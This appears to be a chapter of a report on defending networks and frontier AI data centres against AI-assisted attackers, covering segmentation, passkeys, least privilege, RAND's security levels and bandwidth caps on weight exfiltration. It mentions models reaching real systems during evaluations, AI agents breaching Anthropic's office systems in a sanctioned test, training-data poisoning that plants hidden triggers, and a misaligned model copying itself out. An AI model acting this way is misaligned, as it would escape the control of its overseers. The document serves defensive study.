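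Nobody was watching the network either. Fifteen hours is long enough for a security team to notice an intruder and cut off the machines involved, so barriers that only slow an attack can still help stop it. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an academic study, put AI agents in charge of hardening the machines, looking for intrusions and responding during the attack. Attackers then succeeded in 0 to 55 percent of cases, depending on the scenario. The agents did both hardening and response, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

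The *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), an earlier academic test with several connected machines, found that the best models, which dated from autumn 2025, succeeded on half of its cyber-range challenges. None of these figures isolates the effect of segmentation, because the ranges also differ in many other ways. A fair comparison would run the same model against the same ten machines, once with the flat network and once with the 16 connections of the hospital example, and measure how far it gets each time.

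Criminals do not yet have an unrestricted copy of GPT-6.2 Astra, but they may soon have something similar. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi, whose weights came out in November, does about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three of AISI's better-secured ranges, though neither model completed the hardest one. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on cyberattacks. If that gap holds, a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra will become free to download between about March and June 2027.

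### Restarting what an intruder has taken over

Isolation limits where an intruder can go. A self-healing system also limits how long the intruder can stay, by replacing a compromised component with a clean copy. This is practical in the cloud, where programs often run in containers that start from a stored image in seconds.

*Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (Gijsen, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues, 2026) tests software of this kind from TNO, a Dutch research institute. The software builds on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, which regularly checks whether each container is working and restarts any that fails to respond. TNO's software places a small guard program next to each container to intercept these checks. If the guard has detected signs of a break-in followed by signs of malicious code, it does not respond, and Kubernetes restarts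 the container. The restart erases anything the intruder left in memory or temporary files.

The researchers attacked a deliberately vulnerable website in two ways, ten times each. The system detected every attack and removed the malicious code. On average, it took 3.2 and 3.8 seconds to detect the two kinds of attack and a little over nine seconds to restart the container. However, the researchers wrote the attack scripts by hand and did not use the AI agent that they plan to use as the attacker. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism works against a fixed, repeated attack, but an attacker that adapts after being removed may be harder to stop.

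Gijsen and colleagues then used a mathematical model to study a service with four identical containers, of which on average at least three should be running and clean. If a break-in takes ten minutes and an infection spreads to the next container in 15 seconds, the system has 18 seconds to react. If a break-in takes one minute, it has three seconds. They consider the 75 percent target feasible in every case they studied, but three seconds is less than the detection time they measured, even without the guard's wait for the next check from Kubernetes, so the current version would probably miss the target against the fastest attacker.

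Repeated attacks also slowed the defence. After five restarts, Kubernetes began to delay further ones, because it normally treats a container that keeps restarting as broken. The guard also ignored repeats of the same attack technique for 60 seconds to avoid overreacting. An attacker who learned either rule could keep attacking until the defence slowed down. But removing the limits would let an attacker take the service offline by deliberately triggering restarts, so the operator has to balance the two risks.

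A restart leaves the vulnerability in place, so the intruder in this experiment could keep breaking in until somebody patched the website. A restart also cannot undo the theft of a password that the intruder copied in the first ten seconds. Self-healing is most useful for keeping a service running until the patch arrives.

### How well organisations segment their networks

Many organisations have less isolation than their network diagrams suggest. The Cloud Security Alliance says that many, if not most, physical networks are still fairly flat internally. Cloud networks are much easier to divide, but companies often moved their old data-centre designs into the cloud unchanged. Organisations that began microsegmentation typically finished it for only a small part of their network.

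*Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports an analysis by the security company Forescout, which found that operational technology (OT) and medical devices often share network segments with other equipment. The 13 percent is a share of segments, not machines, and a segment that is not fully isolated may still be behind a firewall. But machines in the same segment can usually contact one another without passing through a firewall, so an infected office computer can usually reach a medical pump in its segment directly.

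Malware has also reached networks that their owners considered disconnected. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection. It could spread on USB drives, and it probably got in on an infected drive or a contractor's laptop. In 2003 the Slammer worm entered the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall. It disabled a safety display for several hours, though the reactor was already shut down.

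In both cases a contractor or a piece of equipment crossed the boundary for ordinary business reasons. Claude found a similar crossing at Monterrey's water utility, and AI will make such forgotten links easier to find everywhere. Defenders can also use AI to find them. The Cloud Security Alliance advises owners to use AI models with safe tools to examine their own networks as an attacker would.

AI developers have also had trouble with isolation, even when they knew they were running capable attackers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

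### Putting the worst outcomes beyond software

Even if an intruder may eventually reach the controls, the owner can limit what the controls can do. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, calls its method for this Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering. Steffenson describes the steps in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*. Engineers identify the functions that must not fail, work out exactly how the system delivers them, and redesign it so that no digital command can cause the most catastrophic failures, which they can do without disconnecting everything.

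A water works that treats 400,000 litres an hour needs 0.8 kilograms of chlorine an hour for a dose of 2 milligrams per litre. If its dosing pump can deliver 20 kilograms an hour, an intruder who controls the pump can raise the dose to 50 milligrams per litre. Operators usually protect the controller with passwords, firewalls and alarms. A consequence-driven design would fit a smaller pump that delivers at most 1.6 kilograms an hour. The dose then cannot exceed 4 milligrams per litre, the US limit for drinking water, whatever the controller commands.

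That holds only while the water flows at the normal rate. An intruder who can also halve the flow doubles the dose to 8 milligrams per litre. Engineers who looked only at the pump would miss this, which is why the method requires them to trace the whole function first. They could use a dosing pump driven by the flowing water, so that the chlorine slows down with the water. The intruder could still stop the dosing and send out untreated water. Preventing that requires a separate safeguard, such as a shut-off valve that closes mechanically when the chlorine supply fails.

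A mechanical limit of this kind has no software for an AI system to search, so it stays as strong when models improve. It lowers *V* in the attacker's inequality for a saboteur, even one who gets past every barrier. It doesn't limit what a thief can learn from copied patient records. A criminal can also still demand a ransom, because encrypting the billing system can be enough to stop a utility from working normally.

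Steffenson argues that the method is becoming cheaper relative to tools, analysts and monitoring, because spending on those keeps rising as attacks improve, while a redesign is a one-time investment. He gives no figures, and his laboratory developed the method. The argument is most convincing for new plants, where a smaller pump costs no more than a large one. In an old plant, the owner has to pay for new equipment and a shutdown to install it, and may later need the larger pump's extra capacity.

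### What isolation costs

Isolation removes connections that people were using. A hospital that puts a data diode on its ventilation controls can no longer adjust them from the office, so an engineer has to drive in if they need adjusting at night. Patches no longer arrive automatically either. AISI gave its test agents internet access because real attackers have it, and tightened that access only after some agents acted against real systems.

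When isolation blocks something staff need, they ask for exceptions. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that changing a firewall rule can take weeks or months in an organisation with a complex network. That delay makes people reluctant to remove exceptions they may need again, and tempts them to ask for broader rules than the job requires. Microsegmentation can take years because somebody has to map which programs depend on which before blocking anything, and rushing it can break working services.

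One exception can undo much of this protection. Suppose, after the hospital's two changes, a technician lets the file server contact the administration server again to fix a problem with backups, then forgets to remove the rule. The records server, the file server and all three office computers can again reach all nine other machines. Only the website, its database and the ventilation equipment are still limited in what they can reach. The new rule is one of 17, and it wouldn't look unusual to someone reviewing the list line by line. A tool that recalculates reach after each change would catch the problem immediately.

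The administration server kept its reach of nine throughout the example, and most real networks have several machines like it. Systems that install updates, make backups, monitor performance or check logins have to contact everything they serve, on both sides of every boundary. The October attack on ConnectWise's customers went through identities of this kind. Attackers also target the boundary devices themselves, and the Cloud Security Alliance notes several campaigns against network equipment in the weeks when its paper was being written.

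Owners can reduce this risk by giving each zone its own administration server, so that an intruder who takes over one does not gain control of the others. This costs more and adds systems to patch. Zero Energy had a separate management network, but the models still took control of the research machines. The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends that management interfaces block all traffic from untrusted networks and require more than a password. It warns that login services need the most protection, because every other system relies on them to verify users. An intruder who signs in there as an administrator can get through the firewalls without attacking them.

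## Intrusions that need no software vulnerability

Patches, memory safety and correctness proofs do not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, persuades an employee over the phone to reset a password, or takes over a supplier's access. They also do not fix accounts that have more permissions than their owners need. The more often attackers rely on these weaknesses, the smaller the share of intrusions that perfect code would prevent.

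### How attackers first get in

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* and *M-Trends 2026*, from Google's incident-investigation business Mandiant, count breaches by how they began. Phishing means sending deceptive messages, and pretexting is Verizon's term for deceiving someone in a live exchange, often by phone.

| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | 32% |
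| Phishing | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Live deception | 6% (pretexting) | 11% (voice phishing) |
| Stolen or misused credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Access that another attacker had already gained | not listed | 10% |
| Compromised or malicious website | not listed | 8% |
| Insider | left out | 6% |
| Supplier | counted separately | 5% |

Exploits account for just under a third of cases in both the Verizon and Mandiant reports. Deception and credentials together account for 35 percent of Verizon's cases, while deception, credentials, insiders and suppliers together account for 37 percent of Mandiant's. Code without vulnerabilities would have prevented few of these intrusions. The remaining cases are harder to classify, because when an attacker takes over another group's access, that group may have gained it through an exploit.

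The samples differ considerably. Verizon pools more than 22,000 breaches from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces and insurers, and its percentages exclude employees' errors and misuse. It also collected cases in bulk from large extortion campaigns, so a single campaign can shift the percentages. Mandiant counts only targeted attacks that its own staff investigated in 2025 and could trace to an initial point of entry. Both samples predate Mythos Preview and its successors, so the share of exploits may have risen since.

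The two reports seem to disagree most about suppliers because they count different cases. Verizon finds third-party involvement in 48 percent of breaches, including those where attackers exploited a flaw in a supplier's product on the victim's own machines. Its figure therefore overlaps heavily with the exploits in the table. Mandiant reports 5 percent, counting only attackers who used a foothold in one organisation to enter another.

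Counting only the first step of a breach also understates the role of credentials, which attackers misused at some stage in 39 percent of the breaches Verizon studied. Exploits matter much less in cloud systems, where SecurityWeek reports that they began only 6 percent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated, while voice phishing began 23 percent.

### Why a login key defeats a fake website

Suppose a hospital employee follows a link to a copy of the hospital's login page and enters a password. The attacker passes the password to the real site. If the real site requires a six-digit code, the attacker requests it through the fake page and passes it on before it expires. The employee's only protection is to notice the wrong address. In Verizon's data on simulated email attacks, the median click rate was 1.4 percent. If 200 employees each independently have a 1.4 percent chance of clicking,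 the chance that at least one does is 94 percent.

A passkey, or login key, takes that judgement away from the employee. Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026), in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, describe how it works:

1. At registration, the employee's phone or security key creates a pair of matching keys for the hospital's web address. The private key stays under the control of the device or its password manager, and the hospital's server stores the public one.
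2. At each login, the server sends a random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser passes the challenge to the device, along with the address of the site it is connected to.
4. The employee unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the challenge with the private key for that address.
5. The server checks the signature with the public key.

On the fake site, the browser passes the fake address to the device, which has no key for it. Even an employee who is completely fooled by the page therefore has no credential to give away. AI lets an attacker write a fluent, tailored message to every employee, but this doesn't change the address check or help anyone forge a signature.

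Attackers can still bypass passkeys. Berladskyy and Aßmuth rate one method as easy, which is to show a fake page that claims passkeys are unavailable and asks for the password instead. This works wherever the real site still accepts passwords. They also got a victim's browser to trust a fake site under the real address, but that attack first requires access to the victim's device. An organisation therefore gets the full benefit of passkeys only after it switches off password login.

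The help desk then becomes a more attractive target. Mandiant describes a group that phoned help desks posing as employees and asked for password resets and changes to their login protection. In another campaign, callers persuaded staff to connect the attackers' version of a legitimate business application to their company's data. A passkey does not prevent this, because a logged-in employee grants the permission. AI can make such calls cheaper and more convincing. However persuasive the caller is, a help desk can protect itself by calling the employee back on a number it already has.

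So far, AI-written messages have not visibly raised phishing's share of breaches. Verizon and Anthropic examined 793 malicious users of Anthropic's models and found that phishing made up 44 percent of the break-in methods they sought AI help with. Phishing began 16 percent of the breaches in Verizon's data, the same share as a year earlier. The number of attacks could still have grown while phishing's share stayed constant.

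### How much multi-factor login helps

The best field evidence concerns older kinds of multi-factor login, which require a second proof besides the password, such as a code from a phone. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied Microsoft's business accounts from April to September 2022. They estimated break-ins across all accounts from a sample of suspicious sessions that specialists had reviewed by hand. Attackers broke into about 1.007 percent of accounts without multi-factor login and 0.0079 percent of those with it, a reduction of 99.2 percent.

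The study was not a randomised trial, and organisations that turn on multi-factor login are probably more careful in other ways too. Even if those other precautions alone had cut their risk to a tenth of everyone else's, multi-factor login would still have removed 92 percent of the remaining risk. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells the login service, but the effect is so large that even considerable bias would not explain all of it. Their finding that over 99.99 percent of protected accounts stayed secure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 99 percent of unprotected accounts did too.

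Meyer and colleagues also found 7,861 accounts protected by multi-factor login where attackers had the right password and tried to use it. Multi-factor login stopped 98.6 percent of these attacks. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66 percent of cases, and an authentication app failed in just under 1 percent.

These averages may not hold against AI. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, in which extra login checks stopped all automated attacks, 96 percent of bulk phishing and 76 percent of targeted attacks. AI makes it affordable to run targeted attacks on everyone. If bulk phishers became as successful as the targeted attackers in that study, the share of their attacks getting through would rise from 4 to 24 percent. This is a good reason to replace codes with passkeys, although neither study measured how many more attacks passkeys would prevent.

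### Credentials that expire and accounts that can do little

Programs need credentials too. The hospital's website could log in to its database with a permanent password, or it could request a new token (a temporary digital pass) every hour. Someone who steals a credential at a random moment can use it for half its lifetime on average, which is six months for a one-year key and 30 minutes for an hourly token.

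Short credential lifetimes mainly hurt the trade in stolen access. Verizon found that criminals typically charge about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. Among ransomware victims with a known credential leak in the preceding year, half had one in the 95 days before the attack became public. A token that expires after an hour would have been useless long before most of those attacks, though Verizon does not show that the attackers used the leaked credentials.

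An AI agent can use a token as soon as it finds one, so even a token that expires in an hour may give an attacker enough time. Even in 2025, Mandiant saw one group of attackers hand access to another in under 30 seconds. An intruder who controls the machine that requests the tokens can also keep requesting new ones, though each token still becomes useless once it expires.

Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its job requires, which limits what a thief can do with a working credential. The website's account should be able to add appointments but not read diagnoses or create users. Permissions can form chains, as network connections do. If a clerk's account can reset an administrator's password, an intruder who takes over the clerk's account can become an administrator.

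These chains are common. Verizon reports that in 16 percent of organisations where analysts had mapped permissions, an intruder with an ordinary account had at least an 80 percent chance of taking over a key administrative account or system. Intruders seldom needed a vulnerability for this step, and exploited one to gain higher privileges in only 9 percent of the incidents for which Verizon had enough detail.

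An AI agent can search for such chains much faster than a person, but it cannot use a permission that nobody has granted. Owners can run the same search first, but deciding which permissions people need takes longer. Verizon found that suppliers took almost eight months to correct half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in their cloud accounts, compared with about a month for missing or faulty multi-factor login.

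Least privilege also helps against insiders. Passkeys don't keep them out, because they have genuine employee logins. Most of the insiders in Mandiant's cases were North Korean IT workers.

### Secure default settings

A product has secure defaults if it is safe as installed and the owner has to act to make it less safe. Verizon's data on password settings show how much this matters. Most systems enforce complex passwords from the start, and in the median organisation, fewer than 1 percent of accounts break the rule. But owners often have to turn on other protections themselves, and 97 percent of devices failed the check on how many wrong passwords are allowed before an account locks.

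Default settings also have to protect against leaked passwords as well as weak ones. In the median organisation, 4 percent of accounts had passwords that had already leaked, and complexity doesn't help once an attacker has a copy of the password.

AI agents can look for weak settings at thousands of organisations at once, but account lockouts still limit how many passwords they can guess. If an account allows five wrong passwords every 15 minutes, an attacker gets 480 guesses a day at that account, however fast the model is. The limit doesn't stop an attacker who already has the right password.

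### Tampering at a supplier

In 2025 attackers stole access tokens, or the keys for making them, from Salesloft Drift, a sales tool that many companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce. According to Verizon, the attackers then used the tokens to copy those records. The attack did not require a flaw in the companies' own software. Short-lived tokens would not have helped if the attackers could make new ones, but a company that had let the tool read only a few fields would have exposed less data.

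Suppliers also deliver software, and an attacker can tamper with it on the way. A digital signature lets the customer's machine check that an update came from someone holding the maker's signing key and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. Signatures did not stop the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, because the attackers added a back door to the company's network-management software while the company was building it, before signing. Customers' machines therefore accepted the update as genuine.

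A reproducible build can expose this kind of tampering. The maker publishes the source code and exact build instructions, and anyone who follows them gets the same file, byte for byte. Independent builders then compare hashes, short fingerprints computed from the file. If someone has tampered with the maker's build server, the hash of the maker's file will differ from everyone else's. For this to work, developers have to remove anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps.

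Comparing builds doesn't reveal malicious code in the published source, because every build will include it. AI makes such code easier to write and disguise, and coding assistants that install packages on their own can spread it quickly, as they did with LiteLLM. But AI gives an attacker no practical way to make an altered program match the original's hash.

### AI agents that correct settings

A configuration baseline is a list of recommended settings that a scanner can check automatically. The evidence that following one prevents break-ins is much weaker than the evidence for multi-factor login. Verizon notes that about a third of the known techniques for stealing credentials or gaining privileges have a configuration change among their recommended countermeasures. This figure reflects expert judgement about what should help. It doesn't measure how much a baseline reduces break-ins, which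 would require comparing similar organisations with and without one.

Keeping to a baseline is tedious, so it is an obvious job for AI. In *SHIELDS*, Hamara, Horne and colleagues (2026) had AI agents apply the US Defense Department's baseline to three machines running Rocky Linux, a free operating system for servers. One agent decides whether a failed check is safe to fix, and another proposes a correction. Two more agents review the proposal before the system applies it and scans again. If the check still fails, the error goes back to the agent that proposes corrections, which gets up to three attempts.

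The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had the best result, correcting 110 of 150 findings (73 percent) on the largest machine. On the smallest, it corrected four of 13, and the six models tested ranged from 8 to 36 percent. Hamara and colleagues think the large machine had more easy findings, such as wrong file permissions. They also say that machine started with about 250 findings, but don't explain why the results count only 150. Out of 250, 110 corrections would be 44 percent. The agents left disk partitions and file systems alone because a mistake there could destroy data or stop the machine from starting.

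The 73 percent is therefore a share of checks that passed on a second scan. Nobody attacked the machines. A compliance score usually gives a trivial setting and a dangerous one similar weight, whereas an attacker may need only one dangerous setting. Suppose each finding has a 2 percent chance of giving an attacker a way in, independently of the others. The chance of at least one way in is

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%

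before the corrections and

1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55%

after them. The agents have removed 73 percent of the findings but only about 42 percent of the risk. If they fixed the easy findings and left the dangerous ones, the benefit would be smaller still.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RvB*, tested their repairs with attacks. They chose ten vulnerabilities in a pharmacy management program written in PHP. Over five rounds, one AI agent attacked the program and reported what worked, and a second repaired the code. By the end, the attack failed and the program still worked in nine of the ten cases.

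The second condition matters because a repair can stop an attack by breaking the service. This happened in up to 60 percent of cases in a comparison system whose agents cooperated instead of attacking each other's work. The agents in RvB broke no services, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the attacker's precise reports, which showed the repairing agent what to change.

Ten is a small sample, and nine successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56 to nearly 100 percent. The attacker and the defender also ran on the same model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, so a stronger attacker might have got past some of the repairs. The agents repaired code, so the result doesn't show how well the approach would work for settings. To find out, researchers could run SHIELDS on a set of machines, have the same capable attacker try to break in before and after, and check each time that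 the machines still do their normal work.

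## Protecting the data centres that hold frontier AI models

A data centre that trains or runs a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time) needs all of these defences at once, because its likely attackers include states that can afford every kind of intrusion. The main target is the file containing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens, so for the price of training GPT-4, someone with a stolen copy could generate more than 15 trillion tokens.

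A thief also escapes the developer's safeguards, such as refusals and account bans. Someone with the weights can run the model unmonitored on private machines and retrain it to stop refusing. The developer cannot take the copy back. How much an attacker gains depends on which models are already free to download. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind frontier models on cyberattacks, so a stolen model would give an attacker a lead of a few months in that field, or more if the developer had not yet released it.

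Measures that keep model weights from leaving a data centre do little against two other kinds of attack. An intruder who alters the training data or code could give a model a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen phrase. An intruder could also run the model on the developer's own chips.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The level 5 measures in the table come from *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026).

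| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, least privilege |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, physical login keys |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, interfaces that make copying hard |
| 4 | Routine operations of the leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, encrypted computing |
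| 5 | Top-priority operations of the same states | A disconnected network, tamper-resistant AI chips |

RAND's experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed much more about what states can do. Their scores also date from 2024, and in AISI's tests GPT-6.2 Astra has since cheaply done work that until recently would have needed a skilled team. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND work, likewise expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources. A data centre that could stop criminal syndicates in 2024 may therefore no longer reach level 3, even if nothing in it has changed.

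RAND's framework covered only the theft of weights. Thiergart and colleagues later widened it to include sabotage, research software, and the data going into and coming out of a model. They count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, though their draft has no measures specific to that threat yet. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years, a budget of up to $1 billion, and skills years ahead of anything public.

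RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies five similar security levels to the know-how behind better models. This know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation can reveal some of it.

### What the developers claim

Developers' safety policies tie security to what a model can do, and some use RAND's scale. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended RAND's level 2, 3 or 4, depending on the model's abilities. Anthropic uses its own scale, and brought its ASL-3 standard into force with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. That standard is meant to stop most criminals, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. By that description, it falls short of RAND's level 4 and does not fully meet level 3.

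A company that sets a security target has not necessarily met it. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who also worked on the draft standard, said the labs' security levels were "not publicly stated anywhere". She estimated that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few starting on level 4. Thiergart is well placed to judge because she works with several labs' security staff, but her estimate is for the whole industry and can't show which level a particular company has reached.

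Outside audits would be better evidence, but the methods for them still need work. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what the field should do. Protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh in importance. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells such assessments, although the participants did the ranking and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper.

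### Few machines, signed code and two people

The level 5 design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside. The network contains smaller zones called weight enclaves, each within a single building. Only machines in an enclave can read the weights, and training, fine-tuning and answering requests all happen there.

An enclave runs only programs that someone has tested and cryptographically signed, so researchers cannot write and run code interactively on an enclave machine. Experiments written by a model run elsewhere on the network, in a confined environment with few permissions. This lets the enclave stay small enough to inspect, which is also why Amazon moved isolation into a separate engine. Formal proof might suit the gateway that controls what leaves the enclave, since its job is easy to state.

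Sensitive operations on the weights need two people's approval. Suppose 20 people have access and each independently has a 1 percent chance of working for a foreign service. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%,

while the chance that at least two do is 1.7 percent. Halving the number of people with access lowers these to about 10 and 0.4 percent. The benefit shrinks if the second person approves whatever a colleague asks for, and disappears if an intruder can take over both accounts through one login service. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting a cryptographic key between the two people, which removes the dependence on a login service.

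The same reasoning applies to equipment. Traffic between buildings must pass through two encryption devices in series, each from a different manufacturer. Suppliers and parts are also inspected, because a back door built into a chip at the factory would bypass every other measure.

Incoming data is a harder problem. The draft requires a separate holding area where software, and sometimes people, screen outside data for attempts to poison training or manipulate a model. But according to the draft, the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. Tampering with training may take very little data, so limiting the volume would not help much.

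### Encrypted memory and physical attacks

Weights normally sit unencrypted in memory while a model runs, where anyone who controls the server can copy them. Confidential computing keeps them encrypted everywhere except inside a protected processor. In the level 5 design, that processor is the accelerator, the specialised chip that does the model's arithmetic. It works roughly like this:

1. The accelerator proves its identity, and which firmware it is running, with a key the manufacturer built in. This is called attestation.
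2. The owner sends it the encrypted weights.
3. The accelerator blocks the rest of the server from its memory, and only then decrypts them.
4. It encrypts its results before letting the server read them.

An intruder with full control of the server's operating system would then see only encrypted data. Current chips offer less protection. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code, and that commercial makers do not promise to stop physical attacks.

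In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, a practical physical attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000. They recorded the encrypted traffic between a server's memory and its processor. Because the encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, they could use the repetitions to recover secret keys, including one that an Intel processor uses for attestation. Someone with that key can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one and receive secrets meant for the protected machine. The attack requires physical access to the server as well as control of its software, which rules out most criminals, but a state might recruit a technician to carry it out.

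Encrypted memory therefore needs guards and locked racks around it, and the draft also calls for chips that detect tampering and can erase their secrets. The weights still have to be unencrypted inside the chip while it computes, so an attacker who can open a working chip could in principle read them.

Even when all code is signed, an intruder who controls the server could leak the weights by running approved operations in a harmful order. For example, one operation might copy data to a scratch area and another might export that area's contents as output, each harmless alone. The chip could refuse any sequence that nobody has approved, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, engineers could merge the steps into larger programs and check each one as a whole, which needs no help from the chip maker but makes the software more complicated.

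Participants in a study by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights eighth. Neither was among their six most cost-effective priorities, which were mostly cheaper measures such as playbooks and shared information.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

If all of this fails, the size of the weights still helps the defender. RAND put frontier models at terabytes. The outputs that researchers need are far smaller, so the owner can fit hardware that caps how fast anything leaves the enclave. The time a theft takes is

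*t* = 8 × *S* / *R*,

where *S* is the size in bytes and *R* the rate in bits per second. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which takes 800 seconds at 10 gigabits a second and 8 million seconds at 1 megabit. The table adds two smaller files.

| Cap on outgoing data | 1 terabyte | 250 gigabytes | 50 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 6 hours | 1 hour |
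| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days | 5 days |

Thiergart and colleagues write that such a cap can prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". Strictly, it only delays the theft, since an undetected attacker would have the full terabyte after 93 days. The delay is still valuable because it gives defenders three months to notice the attack and would use up roughly half to three quarters of a four-to-seven-month lead over open models. The draft leaves open what the cap should be for each model.

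The smaller files matter because a thief could compress the weights before copying them out, or take a smaller model from the same family. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits. Rounding to 4 bits cuts the file to a quarter of its size and the copying time from 93 days to 23, usually with a modest loss of quality. A thief could also use distillation, which trains a new model on the old one's answers instead of copying its weights. Those answers leave through the permitted channel, so a cap set for the weights will not stop distillation, though the resulting model is usually weaker than the original.

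A cap on outbound data also has to apply to all the enclaves combined. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each can send 1 megabit a second, an intruder in all ten can copy a different tenth of the model from each and have the whole model in a little over nine days.

People can carry data out much faster than a capped cable can send it. A terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, and someone who walks out with one after an hour has moved data at over 2 gigabits a second. The draft bans wireless devices from these rooms, requires two authorised people to be present at all times, and puts interlocking doors at every entrance. But under the draft, large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted drives, which creates another physical route out, so the keys to those drives need as much protection as the weights.

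The largest limitation of capping outgoing traffic is that public services need to send out so much data. If a company sends its users a trillion tokens a day at four bytes each, it sends 4 terabytes a day, or about 370 megabits a second. A cap that allows this traffic would also allow a terabyte of weights out in six hours. An intruder who used only 1 percent of that traffic, to avoid notice, would need 25 days. At 1 megabit a second, an enclave can send out about 2.7 billion tokens a day, which could be enough for a research team but not for a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues focus mainly on internal research. They suggest sending out less data by removing a model's written reasoning from its answers, or by exporting only a plan for a weaker model outside the enclave to carry out. They say the owner needs other controls if a model's outputs are not much smaller than its weights.

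### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers who look for flaws, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). The agents got in through software from other companies, used for tasks such as administration and sales. Neither the suppliers' names nor the details of the flaws are public.

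The 12 hours need some context. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent days trying to break into its own software and failed. If so, the 12 hours probably cover only the attack on the suppliers' products. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from a Chinese news site that summarises the *Washington Post*'s reporting, gives the most detail on what the agents reached:

- meeting records, salaries and job offers;
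- internal chat messages about advanced models;
- some business contacts of customers and partners, and basic user account records.

Anthropic says the agents did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It disabled the affected products until their suppliers had confirmed a fix.

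Each company accuses the other of giving a slanted account. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated what the findings mean for national security, broke some of the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and Anthropic has a reputation to defend. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that investors value Cathedral at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies have contracts with it. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed the draft report for the *Post*. He judged the problem significant and common to all companies that connect outside applications to their systems, and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

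The case is good evidence that AI agents can quickly get into a leading AI developer's office systems, but it shows little about whether they could reach the model weights. A strong barrier may have stopped the agents, or they may never have tried, since Cathedral says it deliberately limited its access. Anthropic's statement is also the only public evidence that the weights stayed out of reach.

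The data the agents did reach could still help someone steal a model. Chat messages about advanced models may contain the know-how that RAND's 2026 report covers. Salaries and job offers would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to bribe, and bribery is one of the 38 methods on RAND's list. A same-day response protects model weights only if outbound transfers are slow. In 24 hours, an intruder could send out about 11 gigabytes through a connection capped at 1 megabit per second, or about 1 percent of a terabyte. An uncapped 10-gigabit-per-second line could carry the whole terabyte in under 15 minutes.

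### What level 5 would cost, and whether it can come soon

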